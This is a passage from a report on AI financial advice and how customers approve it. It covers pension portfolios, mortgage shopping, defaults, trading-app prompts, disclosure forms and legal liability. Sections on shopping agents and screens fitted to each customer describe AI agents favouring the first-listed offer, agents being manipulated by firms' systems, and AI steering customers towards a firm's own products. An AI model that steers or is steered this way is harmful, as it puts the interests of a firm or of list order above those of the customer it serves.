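The models weren't very consistent either. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times for GPT-4o. A saver who asked GPT-4o once would probably have got a different portfolio from the one in the experiment.

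### How much of the advice reached the final portfolios

To measure the advice's influence, Choi and colleagues imagine a line running from the conservative portfolio to the aggressive one. The conservative portfolio is at 0, the aggressive one is at 1, and an even mixture of the two is at 0.5. The position of any other portfolio p is:

a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

A and C are the aggressive and conservative portfolios, each written as a list of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each financial product and adding up the results. A product counts for more when the two AIs disagreed more about it. The riskiest product in the aggressive portfolio counts most, because one AI gave it 30% and the other 5%. A product that neither AI recommended doesn't count at all.

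Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where they started, as a share of the gap between the two AI recommendations. It was 0.368, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.43, so about 37% of the difference between the AI portfolios reached people's final choices.

Suppose one AI recommends holding 30% of a pension in shares and another recommends 70%. If 37% of that difference carried through to savers' final choices, two otherwise similar groups would end up about 15 percentage points apart, perhaps averaging 42% and 57% in shares. With pensions of £100,000, savers in the second group would hold about £15,000 more in shares on average because a different AI advised them. If shares then fell by 30%, their average loss would be about £4,500 larger.

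About 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's version, covering about half the distance on average. Their changes followed the portfolio they were shown and had no detectable connection with the one they weren't shown, so they weren't just tidying up their first attempt.

The advice changed how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with about 14 percentage points more in the five riskiest products than those who saw the conservative one. Their expected return was 1.2 percentage points a year higher, and their portfolios were more volatile. But the two groups did not detectably differ in their Sharpe ratio, the return above a nearly riskless investment per unit of risk. That calculation assumes that the eleven products rise and fall independently, which real funds seldom do.

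More risk for more return might suit a 36-year-old but be a bad idea for a 54-year-old who needs the money at 60. Neither AI had the information to tell these two people apart. The experiment shows that participants moved towards advice that took no account of their circumstances, but not how many ended up with an unsuitable pension.

Half the participants saw a short paragraph explaining the AI's reasoning. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the worry that a fluent explanation written for a particular client makes bad advice more persuasive, because the study could have missed a modest effect and the paragraph was about diversification in general.

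Some people resisted the advice because they overrated their own portfolio. Asked afterwards, 27% said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% actually had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way from their portfolio to the AI's, compared with 26% for everyone else. (These figures are lower than the "half the distance" above because they also count changes unrelated to the advice.) Some may have made the claim to justify a decision they had already made. But customers who overrate their own plan will turn down good proposals as well as bad ones, which raises the false rejection rate without improving detection much.

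The experiment took place in spring 2024, and both models, which were among the best available then, are now old. A current assistant could ask about age and retirement plans before proposing anything, which would make its advice more reasonable to follow. The researchers also barred phones because the table of eleven products wouldn't fit on the screen. Customers who approve a portfolio on a phone may see fewer alternatives to compare it with.

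### When the AI's proposal comes first

The Korean participants had already chosen a portfolio when they saw the AI's, so their own choice could act as an anchor. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received advice gave too much weight to their own first judgement. At an approval step, the AI's proposal usually comes first, and the customer may never have worked out what they would have chosen without it. The experiment didn't measure that case, and the AI's influence there could be well above 37%.

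For example, a saver who would put 40% in shares on her own might get a proposal of 70%. If she chose first and then moved halfway towards the proposal, as the Koreans did on average, she would end up at 55%. If she saw the 70% first, she might cut it to 65%, feel that she had been cautious, and stop. Seeing the proposal first could also have the opposite effect, since someone with no earlier choice to defend may find it easier to change her mind when she thinks about her other savings.

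The options on the approval screen also affect what customers choose. The Korean savers could settle on an allocation between their own and the AI's, but many approval screens only let a customer accept or cancel. A saver whose money is in cash may accept a portfolio with 70% in shares because she thinks it is better than having none, even if she would have changed it given the option.

The experiments on human review differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters whether people get advice before or after they first decide. The German bank's customers, like the Koreans, decided before they heard the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before answering and mostly followed it even when it was wrong, which might suggest that early advice is more powerful. But the European Commission's professionals also saw the AI's grades before they chose, and the grades influenced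 them only weakly. A fair test would give similar savers the same proposal, half of them before they choose and half afterwards.

### Borrowers who stop at one lender

People often settle for the first option without any help from AI. The best evidence comes from US mortgages. FHFA's *National Survey of Mortgage Originations*, which the Federal Housing Finance Agency runs with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), goes to about 6,000 recent borrowers every quarter, and about 23% return usable answers. Bilinski, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *National Survey of Mortgage Originations Public Use File*, give these results for people who bought a home with a mortgage in 2023:

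| Number of lenders or brokers | Seriously considered | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | 66% |
| Two | 39% | 24% |
| Three | 15% | 7% |
| Four or more | 4% | 3% |

Borrowers shop around slightly more than they did in 2013, when 46% considered only one lender or broker and 75% applied to only one. But in 2023 about three-quarters still chose a lender before choosing a type of loan, and 31% reached their lender through a third party, such as an estate agent or a builder. Only 40% checked other sources to confirm the terms were reasonable.

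The table makes borrowers look a little less thorough than they are, because about 44% of these buyers used a mortgage broker, who may have compared several lenders for them. But using a broker doesn't seem to have got them a better price. Bhutta, Fuster and Hizmo (2024), in *Paying Too Much?*, found that borrowers who used a broker paid slightly higher rates than similar borrowers who didn't.

The same researchers estimated what people lose by stopping early. For about 67,500 home loans in 20 US metropolitan areas, they compared the rate each borrower agreed to with the rates other lenders could have offered that day for the same kind of loan. From this they calculated how much a borrower could expect to save by getting one more quote from a random lender.

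Suppose five lenders would offer a borrower 6.0%, 6.1%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.5%, and she has agreed to 6.4%. Calling one of the other four could save her 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 percentage points, or nothing if she reaches the lender offering 6.5%. The average saving is about 0.23 points.

Across the real loans, the average was 0.18 points, or roughly $450 in the first year on a $250,000 mortgage. It was 0.28 points on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, whose borrowers tend to have lower incomes and credit scores. It was 0.04 points on "jumbo" loans, which are too large for the main government-backed schemes and mostly go to people with high incomes. The calculation applies to one borrower acting alone. If everybody made the extra call, lenders would probably change their prices.

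CFPB's *Mortgage data shows that borrowers could save $100 a month (or more)* found a similar spread in 2021 among the 20 largest lenders in each part of the market. The cheapest and most expensive lenders' interest rates were often about half a percentage point apart for similar loans. On a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years, the difference between 6.5% and 7% is $100 a month.

Bhutta and colleagues found that borrowers with more expensive mortgages were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with their lender, which suggests that they were not paying more for quicker or more helpful service.

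British borrowers make similar mistakes. The FCA estimated that about 30% of people who took out a mortgage in 2015 and 2016 could have found a cheaper one with the same key features, and that they paid about £550 a year more than they needed to. It also found that borrowers typically got a suitable and affordable mortgage, so most of this harm came from overpaying rather than from unsuitable products.

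An AI that checks 30 lenders in a few seconds could save people a lot of money, even if some of them approve its first suggestion without much thought. The fair comparison is with what they would have done without the AI, which for many US home buyers means seriously considering only one lender.

### Anchoring, search costs and sensible trust

People may stick with the first option for reasons other than anchoring. One borrower may not get a second quote because they don't want to fill in another set of forms. Another may accept the first option because its source is usually right. In anchoring, the first figure changes how people judge later ones, even when comparing them takes no effort. A borrower who hears 7% first may think 6.7% is a bargain and not ask whether anyone offers 6.4%.

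Most of the mortgage evidence fits search costs and mistaken beliefs better than anchoring. In the survey data that Bhutta and colleagues used, 95% of borrowers were satisfied that they had got the lowest rate they could qualify for. The CFPB analysis notes that most borrowers expected to pay the same price whichever lender they chose, which would give them little reason to get a second quote.

A borrower with a patchy credit record who has finally been approved may also be reluctant to apply to a cheaper lender for fear of rejection. In *Choices of dominated mortgage products by UK consumers*, the FCA research behind the £550 figure, Iscenko points to borrowers' poor information about which mortgages they are eligible for and their habit of returning to a lender they already use.

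One result in the US data does look more like anchoring. Borrowers overpaid more when market rates were low. When the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by one percentage point, the expected saving from another quote fell by about 0.05 points. Yet a given difference in rate costs a borrower about the same in dollars whether rates are high or low. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that after rates fall, people may compare their offer with the higher rates they remember, so a mediocre deal looks good. Another explanation they mention is that lenders are busier when rates are low, so loan officers have less reason to bargain.

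Random assignment in the Korean study shows that the AI's advice changed people's choices, but not whether they were wrong to follow it. For 59% of participants, the AI's portfolio had a better Sharpe ratio than their own first attempt, so moving some way towards it was defensible. It was also reasonable for them to give weight to their own view, because the AI had not collected any information about their plans.

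Trusting the ranking can also be a good reason to choose the first item in a list. If a comparison site puts the best mortgage at the top, picking it saves time. To test whether position alone has an effect, a researcher could shuffle the mortgages, tell people the order is random and see whether they still favour the top one.

Showing three mortgages side by side on an approval screen removes most of the effort of searching, but the first rate may still affect how the other two look. Having an AI do the searching doesn't remove either problem if the AI itself tends to take whatever comes first.

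### AI agents that take the first offer

AI agents do seem to have this tendency, at least when they shop. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study it. Some AI agents act for customers who want something such as a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and others act for the businesses. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives proposals and pays.

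With ideal search results, the best models came close to getting customers the best possible deals. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues found that this gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. If mortgage agents behaved the same way, a lender could win customers by sending its offer a second before its rivals, and would have less reason to cut its rate.

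Position in a list also affects the choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI shoppers on products such as fitness watches and staplers. Moving a product to a different place on the page greatly changed how often they chose it, with everything else equal. The favoured positions differed widely between models, so a customer can't correct for this with a simple rule such as ignoring the top result.

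More recent tests still find a preference for the first option. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers picked the first-listed option in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, compared with 50% for an even split. The share rose to about 65% when they had little other information. When the products did not differ in price or anything else, every model chose the first one almost every time.

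The order in which products are listed harms the customer when it outweighs a difference that matters to them. Choosing the first of two identical products does no harm, because the agent has to pick one somehow. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested both cases with AI models choosing between software tools. When two tools had identical descriptions, the first-listed one's share was 72 percentage points higher for two of the models. When only one tool could do what the user had asked for, the order made no difference to one of those two models, and the paper doesn't give that comparison for the other.

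An agent may well ignore the order of the options if the customer has stated the requirement that decides between them. For example, if a borrower says "I must be able to leave after two years without a fee", the agent has a reason to reject a five-year fix wherever it appears in the list. If the borrower doesn't mention this, two mortgages may look equally good to the agent, and their order could determine which one it chooses.

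Suppose 100 borrowers are in that position, and for each of them only one of the two mortgages is suitable. The agent picks the first one listed 65% of the time. If the order is random, an average of 50 borrowers get the unsuitable mortgage, the same as if the agent tossed a coin. But if the lender offering the unsuitable mortgage pays to be listed first every time, 65 borrowers get it.

The borrowers then have to approve the agent's choice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If the borrowers reject bad choices at the same rate, they stop 13 and let 52 through, which is more than the 50 who would have got the wrong mortgage with a random order and no approval step. They might catch more of the bad choices if the screen showed both mortgages with their exit charges. If it shows only the one the agent picked, they can't tell whether the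 agent chose it on its merits or because it was at the top of the list.

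## How defaults, wording and screen design shape approval

A company can influence what customers approve without changing the product. It can choose how many mortgages to show, tick a box in advance, make declining slower than accepting, state the cost per month instead of in total, or add a countdown. The evidence on such design choices is strongest for workplace pensions, where economists have compared tens of thousands of employees who had the same options but different defaults.

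### Defaults in retirement saving

Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that takes contributions straight from wages. Employees traditionally had to sign up, but with automatic enrolment they join unless they opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after one large company adopted automatic enrolment. According to a later summary by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues, participation rose by 48 percentage points among new hires and by 11 points across the company within fifteen months.

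The default also affected how much people saved and how they invested. A substantial fraction of those who joined under automatic enrolment kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. So the default probably brought in people who would have saved nothing, but kept others at a rate or in a fund they would not have chosen. If the default is 3% of pay in a cash fund, someone earning $50,000 who would otherwise have put 6% into shares saves $1,500 a year less for as long as she keeps the default.

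Later studies found much smaller effects over longer periods. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 US retirement plans and a UK survey panel. Automatic enrolment had the familiar large effect after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest, although savings were more equal. In an earlier summary, Choukhmane explains that employees offset the early gain by saving less later, and predicts a negligible effect on long-term wealth except among the lowest earners.

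*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A simple projection from people's first year at work suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. Allowing for job changes, withdrawals and people who opted out of the increases reduced the estimate to 0.6%.

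Part of the difference came from employees who were not enrolled automatically but later caught up, and part came from people who changed jobs and cashed out an average of 42% of their balances. The sample was small, at nine firms, but the results point in the same direction as Choukhmane's. The economist Jonathan Reuter, reviewing this research, adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt. A worker who saves 3% of her pay and puts the same amount on a credit card may end up worse off.

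In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the automatic increases on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third, whereas earlier research had suggested that about 85% would accept them. People evidently reject defaults, perhaps more often when they notice the change in their pay. Acceptance was higher, at about 60%, in plans run by Vanguard, where employees who change their contribution rate see a screen with their previous choice about automatic increases already selected. That screen might explain part of the gap, but Choi, Laibson and colleagues suggest that employees in their own sample were also more aware of each date.

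### Why people keep a default

Madrian and Shea give two explanations for people staying with the default: inertia, and a belief that the default is a form of investment advice. If a saver stays at a 3% contribution rate because changing it is a nuisance, an easier form should help. If she thinks her employer picked 3% because it suits people like her, an easier form won't make much difference. That belief is more reasonable with an AI adviser, because the option it preselects may be its recommendation.

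Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as if switching away from the default costs them about $250, whereas earlier studies put the cost in the thousands of dollars. His estimate is lower because employees can make up missed contributions later, so they lose less by waiting.

Taken literally, the estimate means people will leave a default alone unless changing it gains them more than about $250. The £20 a year from the slightly better savings account is well below that, but a £7,500 charge for leaving a mortgage early is far above it. Inertia alone should not stop a borrower who knows about the charge from rejecting the mortgage. A borrower who approves it is more likely to have missed the charge or assumed the AI had taken it into account. However, the estimate comes from pension savers, and a mortgage application involves more work.

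Defaults also affect financial choices in poorer countries. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) studied employees in Afghanistan who were randomly assigned different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as offering a 50% match on their savings. Further experiments suggested that defaults worked mainly because people put off tasks whose benefits come later and find it tiring to think through different savings plans.

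An AI can make choosing a savings rate less tiring in two ways. It can calculate what saving 3%, 6% or 10% would provide at retirement, so the customer can compare them. Or it can preselect 6%, so the customer doesn't have to compare. Both make approval easier, but only the first makes the customer more likely to notice if 6% is wrong for them.

### Defaults on the approval screen

Unlike automatic enrolment, an approval step normally means that nothing happens unless the customer acts. This protects people who never look at the proposal. But customers who do open it may find that the company has already filled in the loan term and amount and ticked the box for payment insurance.

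*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a study of trading apps, defines deceptive design as interface elements that could lead people to act against their own interests. One of its examples is an inappropriately high suggested investment. A customer who would have typed £500 into an empty box may press "approve" under £5,000 because the figure was already there, and the record will show consent to £5,000.

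The same researchers, most of whom work for the FCA, use "sludge" to mean friction that puts unreasonable barriers in a customer's way, as when a service is harder to cancel than to join. An approval screen has sludge if accepting takes a fingerprint but declining takes three more screens and a written reason. People who labelled data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took more work, and customers may behave the same way.

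Refusing can also cost people money, in which case staying with the default may be sensible. In UK workplace pensions, the minimum default contribution rose from 2% to 8% of income without a significant increase in the number of people opting out. But people who opted out also gave up an employer contribution, which rose from 1% to 3% of income over the same period, so the decision to stay in partly reflects a good offer. A company that makes its "decline" button hard to find makes refusing harder without improving the offer.

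### Prompts in trading apps

In their experiment, Gathergood and colleagues tested features they had seen on real trading platforms. They gave 9,140 people in the UK a simulated app for five minutes. Participants started with 50p of real money and divided it among nine investments. They could then trade for a 2% fee or earn a penny at a time by copying out short codes. Prices moved unpredictably around a fixed growth rate, so the best plan was to leave the investments alone and copy codes.

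People with a plain version of the app made an average of 13.6 trades. A second group saw pop-up notifications every 15 seconds, including questions about whether it was time to buy or sell a share that had recently gained. They made about 1.5 more trades (11%) than the plain-app group. A third group earned points for buying, which improved their chances in a prize draw. They made about 1.6 more trades (12%), although the draw was worth only about a tenth of a penny to each of them. Flashing prices and a leaderboard of successful traders had no detectable effect on the number of trades.

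The notifications contained nothing that would help participants trade better, and each trade incurred a fee with no expected gain to offset it, so the extra trades could be expected to lose money on average. Participants placed every order themselves, but requiring their consent did not prevent these trades because the pop-ups led them to consent to more of them.

The harm in the experiment was limited. None of the features made participants' final portfolios detectably riskier or reduced their trading earnings, though participants copied fewer codes and earned less from that task. With only 50p at stake, some may have traded for fun. Participants using the plain app already made far more unnecessary trades than the features added, so removing the notifications would not have prevented most unnecessary trades.

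Studies of real investors suggest the same. Gathergood and colleagues cite Moss's finding that notifications about price changes of 5% or more increased trading on Robinhood by 25% immediately afterwards. *Playing the market*, a later study for the FCA, linked app features to investors' trading records. According to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws*, the study found that apps with more of these features tend to attract younger, lower-income users, who trade more frequently and often get worse returns. Such users might have traded heavily on any app, so the randomised experiment is better evidence that the design itself makes a difference.

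An AI agent could make a notification about a rising share more effective by preparing an order for £200 worth and asking for a fingerprint to approve it. A countdown would add time pressure, which may weaken judgement further. With 30 seconds per puzzle, participants in Shaw and Nave's study followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as its right ones.

### What borrowers notice on mortgage forms

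Better design can also help people understand what they are accepting. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, tested this for the US Federal Trade Commission with 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Half read the cost forms then in use, and half read a redesigned version that summarised the main costs in simple language on its first page and left out less important details. Everyone then answered questions about hypothetical loans, and the table shows how many people got each of four points wrong.

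| What people had to recognise | Forms then in use | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| The loan included charges for optional insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Refinancing after two years would trigger a charge | 68% | 44% |
| The loan included a large one-off payment | 30% | 30% |

The insurance result shows how a preselected extra can get through an approval step. Most people using the older forms would have approved the insurance without knowing they were buying it. The redesigned form said more clearly that the insurance was optional, and far more people noticed the charges.

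The refinancing charge is similar to the one facing the borrower who expects to move in two years. The earlier calculation assumed that 80% of people would see the charge, but in this test only 32% recognised it on the older forms and 56% on the new one. If, as before, half of those who see the charge think of the move, and half of that group have another mortgage available, 8% of borrowers avoid the loss with the older forms and 14% with the new one. The approval step is then worth about £520 to the average borrower in that position with the older forms and £910 with the new one, instead of £1,300.

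Even those figures may be too high. The researchers asked participants directly about the charge, which gave them a reason to look for it, whereas an approval screen may just ask whether the customer wants to continue. The researchers also interviewed 36 people who had recently taken out mortgages, using their loan paperwork. Many had agreed to costs or restrictions they didn't know about, and some seemed to learn of them only during the interview.

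The CFPB later developed new forms of its own. Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports a test of them with 858 people. People using the new forms answered 76.2% of questions correctly, compared with 59.3% for those using the old ones. The gap was wider on questions that required comparing two loan offers, at 81.4% against 57.3%.

In one task, participants had to compare a loan's final terms with the original offer, which is similar to approving an application prepared by an AI. They answered 54.9% of those questions correctly with the old forms and 69% with the new ones. A customer who did no better could easily approve a mortgage without noticing that it had changed since they discussed it with the AI.

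Other tests of the CFPB's form were less encouraging. Public Citizen's *Stark et al. on Mortgage Disclosures* cites two experiments in which only 44% of people could identify the cheaper of two loans, about what the researchers would expect from guessing. With the researchers' own form, 74% could. The researchers blame the CFPB's decision to make the annual percentage rate, a yearly rate that includes fees, much less prominent.

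These results may conflict less than they seem to. A borrower can find the interest rate, fees and monthly payment on two loan forms, and so answer most questions about them, without working out which loan costs less overall. But Stark and colleagues were proposing their own form, and the two tests used different questions and loans.

People may also stop reading too soon. Choplin, a co-author of Stark's, told Chicago magazine that borrowers who have heard their rate is 4% look for that figure on the form and stop once they find it, so they can miss that the rate goes up later. An AI's summary could have the same effect. If the summary lists a 5% mortgage rate and no arrangement fee, and the approval screen shows the same terms, the customer may feel they have checked everything.

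### The same mortgage at three prices

A company can make a mortgage look cheap or expensive without stating anything false. Take the borrower who may move in two years and is choosing between the five-year fix at 5% and the mortgage at 5.2% with no exit fee after two years. On the same assumptions as before:

- by monthly payment, the five-year fix is about £30 cheaper
- by interest and exit charge if they leave after two years, it is about £6,500 more expensive
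- by interest over five years, it is about £2,500 cheaper.

The most useful comparison depends on the borrower's plans, but the company chooses which one appears beside the approval button. If the screen shows only monthly payments, a borrower who is about to move could reasonably approve the wrong mortgage.

If the AI knew about the move, it could show the two-year cost. Otherwise, it could show both the two-year and five-year costs and let the borrower recognise which applies.

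### Screens fitted to each customer

The experiments on trading apps and mortgage forms compared a few fixed designs. Mills warns that AI could let firms learn which prompts, presentation and friction work best on each customer, and change them in real time. For example, one borrower might read about a £30 monthly saving while another reads that the rate could end tomorrow.

In the trading-app experiment, flashing prices had no detectable effect on the average number of trades, but they increased trading more among people with low financial literacy than among those with high literacy. Women reacted more strongly than men to notifications and the prize draw. These differences suggest why tailoring might work, though they are less certain than the main results and the experiment did not involve AI.

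Suppose a notification makes half of a company's customers 10 percentage points more likely to accept a proposal, and a countdown has the same effect on only the other half. Showing either feature to everyone raises acceptance by 5 points on average, while showing each customer the one that works on them raises it by 10. The company can do this without a new product if it has enough records of past behaviour to match customers with prompts.

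Tailoring also makes the design harder to check. Lacko and Pappalardo could compare two forms because each participant got one of them. If an AI writes a new explanation for every customer, there is no single form to test, and a regulator would have to examine a large sample of conversations. A feature that looks harmless on average could still strongly affect the people who see it. For this reason, Mills considers it central to have testing, monitoring and records that outsiders can audit.

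How a company steers customers will partly depend on its business. Mills expects financial firms to have more reason to make their AI favour their own products, while platforms might influence choices through rankings, defaults or commercial deals. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* goes further, arguing that developers overwhelmingly give financial AI commercial goals, such as more revenue from each customer. Those goals are a reason to expect steering, but they don't show how often it happens. Human advisers can have commercial goals too, and a lender that keeps selling unsuitable mortgages may face complaints and lose customers.

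Paid recommendations could be especially hard to recognise in a conversation. A web page can show a "sponsored" label beside one of several links, but in a chat the promoted mortgage may be the only one the AI describes, and the customer may ask the same AI every follow-up question. An experiment should measure how many people notice the promotion as well as how many choose the product. It should also include some unsuitable promoted products, because if customers accept those as often as the suitable ones, noticing the label has not helped them choose.

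In a Consumer Reports survey of 4,073 US adults, fewer than 9% completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly in any type of service. But customers can be suspicious of an AI's advice without knowing what it has left out. Someone reading three friendly paragraphs about travel insurance can question the claims in them, but may not think to ask about an exclusion that isn't mentioned.

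### An agent that works for the customer

AI could also protect customers from manipulation if they had the kind of independent agent that Mills suggests. As well as controlling access to their data, the agent could read every lender's full terms and put them in the same format. For each mortgage, it could show the cost of leaving after two years, the cost of staying for five, and any optional extras. That would give the customer something like the redesigned form from the 2007 test, but adapted to their own plans. Lenders would also find it harder to learn which wording persuades a customer they never deal with directly.

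But the agent might have weaknesses too. In the experiments on list order, AI shoppers tended to take the first offer, and Mills warns that firms' systems could manipulate a customer's agent. Lenders might then put less effort into persuading borrowers and more into writing offers that appeal to borrowers' agents. The agent's tidy comparison may also make a bad choice look well researched.

An AI agent also needs access to the products. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare AI agents with earlier software that promised to act for its users, including ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced changes to Chrome that would restrict how extensions could block content, citing security and performance. Developers disagree about how much the changes weakened ad blockers. uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, but Chrome users who want the full version have to switch browsers.

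Banks could restrict customers' agents in a similar way and for similar reasons. Schwab and JPMorgan are already blocking outside agents. Security is a serious concern when software can move someone's savings, but blocking an agent from seeing a bank's rates also keeps those rates out of its comparison. Gamba and colleagues worry about who will set the technical rules. They point to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI to other software. Platform providers make up the governing board of the foundation that now looks after it, and organisations that represent users have no formal role.

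An agent that is separate from the banks may still not stay independent. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting some less intrusive ads through by default, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. An agent that compares mortgages for free might likewise start taking fees from lenders. Customers could pay for the agent themselves, but only 11% of AI users in the Mills Review's survey paid for AI outside work. And 45% of consumers saw no benefit in using AI for their day-to-day finances, so many of them are unlikely to set up an agent to protect themselves.

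### How much an acceptance reveals

Design can change what people accept, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that customers are choosing well. Suppose a company tries three screens, each with the same 1,000 mortgage proposals, of which 50 are unsuitable. On the plain screen, customers accept 60% of both suitable and unsuitable proposals. On the second, a preselected "yes" raises both rates to 90%. The third shows the exit charge in large type beside the button, and customers accept 90% of suitable proposals but only 60% of unsuitable ones, or 88.5% overall.

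| Screen | Suitable mortgages accepted | Unsuitable mortgages accepted | Unsuitable share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 570 | 30 | 5% |
| Preselected "yes" | 855 | 45 | 5% |
| Clear exit charge | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |

On the first two screens, the accepted mortgages are no better as a group than the ones the AI proposed. A simple formula gives the general result:

Odds that an accepted product is suitable = (1 − p)/p × (1 − f)/(1 − d)

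Here p, f and d are the unsuitable share, the false rejection rate and the detection rate from the formula for net benefit. If f equals d, the second fraction is 1, and a customer's acceptance is no evidence that the product is suitable. The odds stay at 19 to 1 whether customers accept 60% of the proposals or 90%. With the clear exit charge, the second fraction is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the odds rise to 28.5 to 1.

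The preselected "yes" could still leave customers better off overall. Compared with the plain screen, it leads to 285 more suitable mortgages and 15 more unsuitable ones. If each unsuitable mortgage costs the customer £5,000, the losses come to £75,000. If each suitable one is worth £1,000, the gains come to £285,000, but at £200 each they come to £57,000, less than the losses. Automatic enrolment in a pension may also help many people who never think about it, but their participation is not evidence that they judged the pension suitable.

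The studies of real savers and borrowers don't give values for f and d. The pension studies show what employees accepted but not which of them would have been better off opting out. The mortgage tests show that a better form helps people notice costs, but participants answered questions about hypothetical loans and didn't have to decide whether to borrow.

The French savings service's acceptance rate could depend heavily on whether silence counts as approval. Its subscribers made the proposed trades after roughly 37% of alerts and made no trades after 56%. If the service had instead traded unless they objected, and everyone who did nothing had still done nothing, the acceptance rate would have been about 93%. The real figure would be lower because some of those people would have objected, but anyone who never opened the email would have been counted as accepting even a terrible proposal.

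## Who bears the loss once a human has approved

Approval is a legal act as well as a check. A customer who taps "approve" without reading has bought the product, and the record is the same as if they had spent an hour on the details. If the product turns out to be unsuitable, who bears the loss depends mainly on who recommended it and whether financial regulation applied to them.

Suppose a woman has £100,000 in savings and will need £60,000 in eighteen months to pay off her mortgage. An AI recommends investing all of it in a portfolio with 80% in share funds. She approves, shares fall by 25%, and she loses £20,000. A suitable recommendation would have kept £60,000 in a savings account and put only the other £40,000 into the portfolio. She would then have lost £8,000. Leaving out interest, the unsuitable recommendation cost her about £12,000.

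### If a regulated firm advised her

An advisory firm may use AI to draft a recommendation, which an adviser signs off before the customer accepts it. In the UK and the EU, the firm must ask about the customer's finances, aims, knowledge of investing and ability to bear losses, and can recommend only something that suits the customer. EU rules that have applied since 2018 make clear that a firm advising through an automated system keeps full responsibility for this assessment. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU.

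US law sets one standard for brokers and another for investment advisers, and neither is lower when software writes the recommendation. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest. An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests first throughout the relationship.

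The firm still owes her these duties after she clicks to approve. The click proves that she agreed to the purchase, and a signed risk warning may help the firm argue that she understood it. Her earlier answers to the firm probably matter more. UK and EU firms can generally rely on a customer's answers unless they should have realised that the answers were wrong, incomplete or out of date. If the questionnaire asked about large upcoming expenses and she left out the mortgage, she may struggle to recover the £12,000. If nobody asked, or the AI left her answer out of the summary it gave the adviser, the firm has a weak defence.

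### If she bought it without advice

If she had bought the same portfolio herself on an investment platform, the platform would have had no duty to check that it suited her. For complex products such as derivatives, UK and EU platforms must ask whether customers have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks, but this "appropriateness" test doesn't cover whether they can afford the loss. Platforms can usually skip the test for an ordinary share fund. In the US, Regulation Best Interest applies only if the broker recommends something.

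The customer's click matters far more here, because only she had to consider whether the portfolio was right for her. She normally bears the £12,000 loss. In the UK, the Consumer Duty still protects her. It has applied to products on sale since July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. She might have a complaint if the platform hid the risk or filled in £100,000 for her, but not merely because the fund was wrong for her.

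A platform can't avoid the suitability duty just by printing "this is not advice" beside the approval button. If its AI considers a customer's age and savings and presents the portfolio as right for her, UK and EU regulators will probably treat that as a personal recommendation. Similarly, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, is more likely to treat a message as a recommendation the more closely it is tailored to one customer. So two platforms could show her the same final screen and owe her different duties, depending on what their AI told her beforehand.

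Since April 2026 the UK has also had "targeted support", in which firms can recommend pensions and investments designed for groups of customers who share characteristics. Mills notes that these recommendations remain general. A portfolio could suit most people in their late fifties with £100,000 to invest but be a mistake for someone who has a mortgage to repay. The firm has to design its suggestion carefully for the group, but it doesn't have to examine each customer's finances as a full adviser would.

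### If a general-purpose chatbot advised her

The customer might instead describe her savings and mortgage to a general-purpose chatbot, which recommends the portfolio anyway. She then buys it on the platform. The chatbot's company had no duty to check that the portfolio suited her, and the platform took her order without advising her.

The UK's FCA currently considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

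Not everyone accepts the FCA's view. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this view deserves serious scrutiny, but acknowledges legal complications, including that UK regulation applies to particular activities carried on "by way of business". A chatbot company charges for subscriptions, but the tool it sells also has non-financial uses, such as writing poems and fixing spreadsheets. Mills wants the FCA to work out how the test applies to such tools, as part of a review to be held within three to six months of his July 2026 report.

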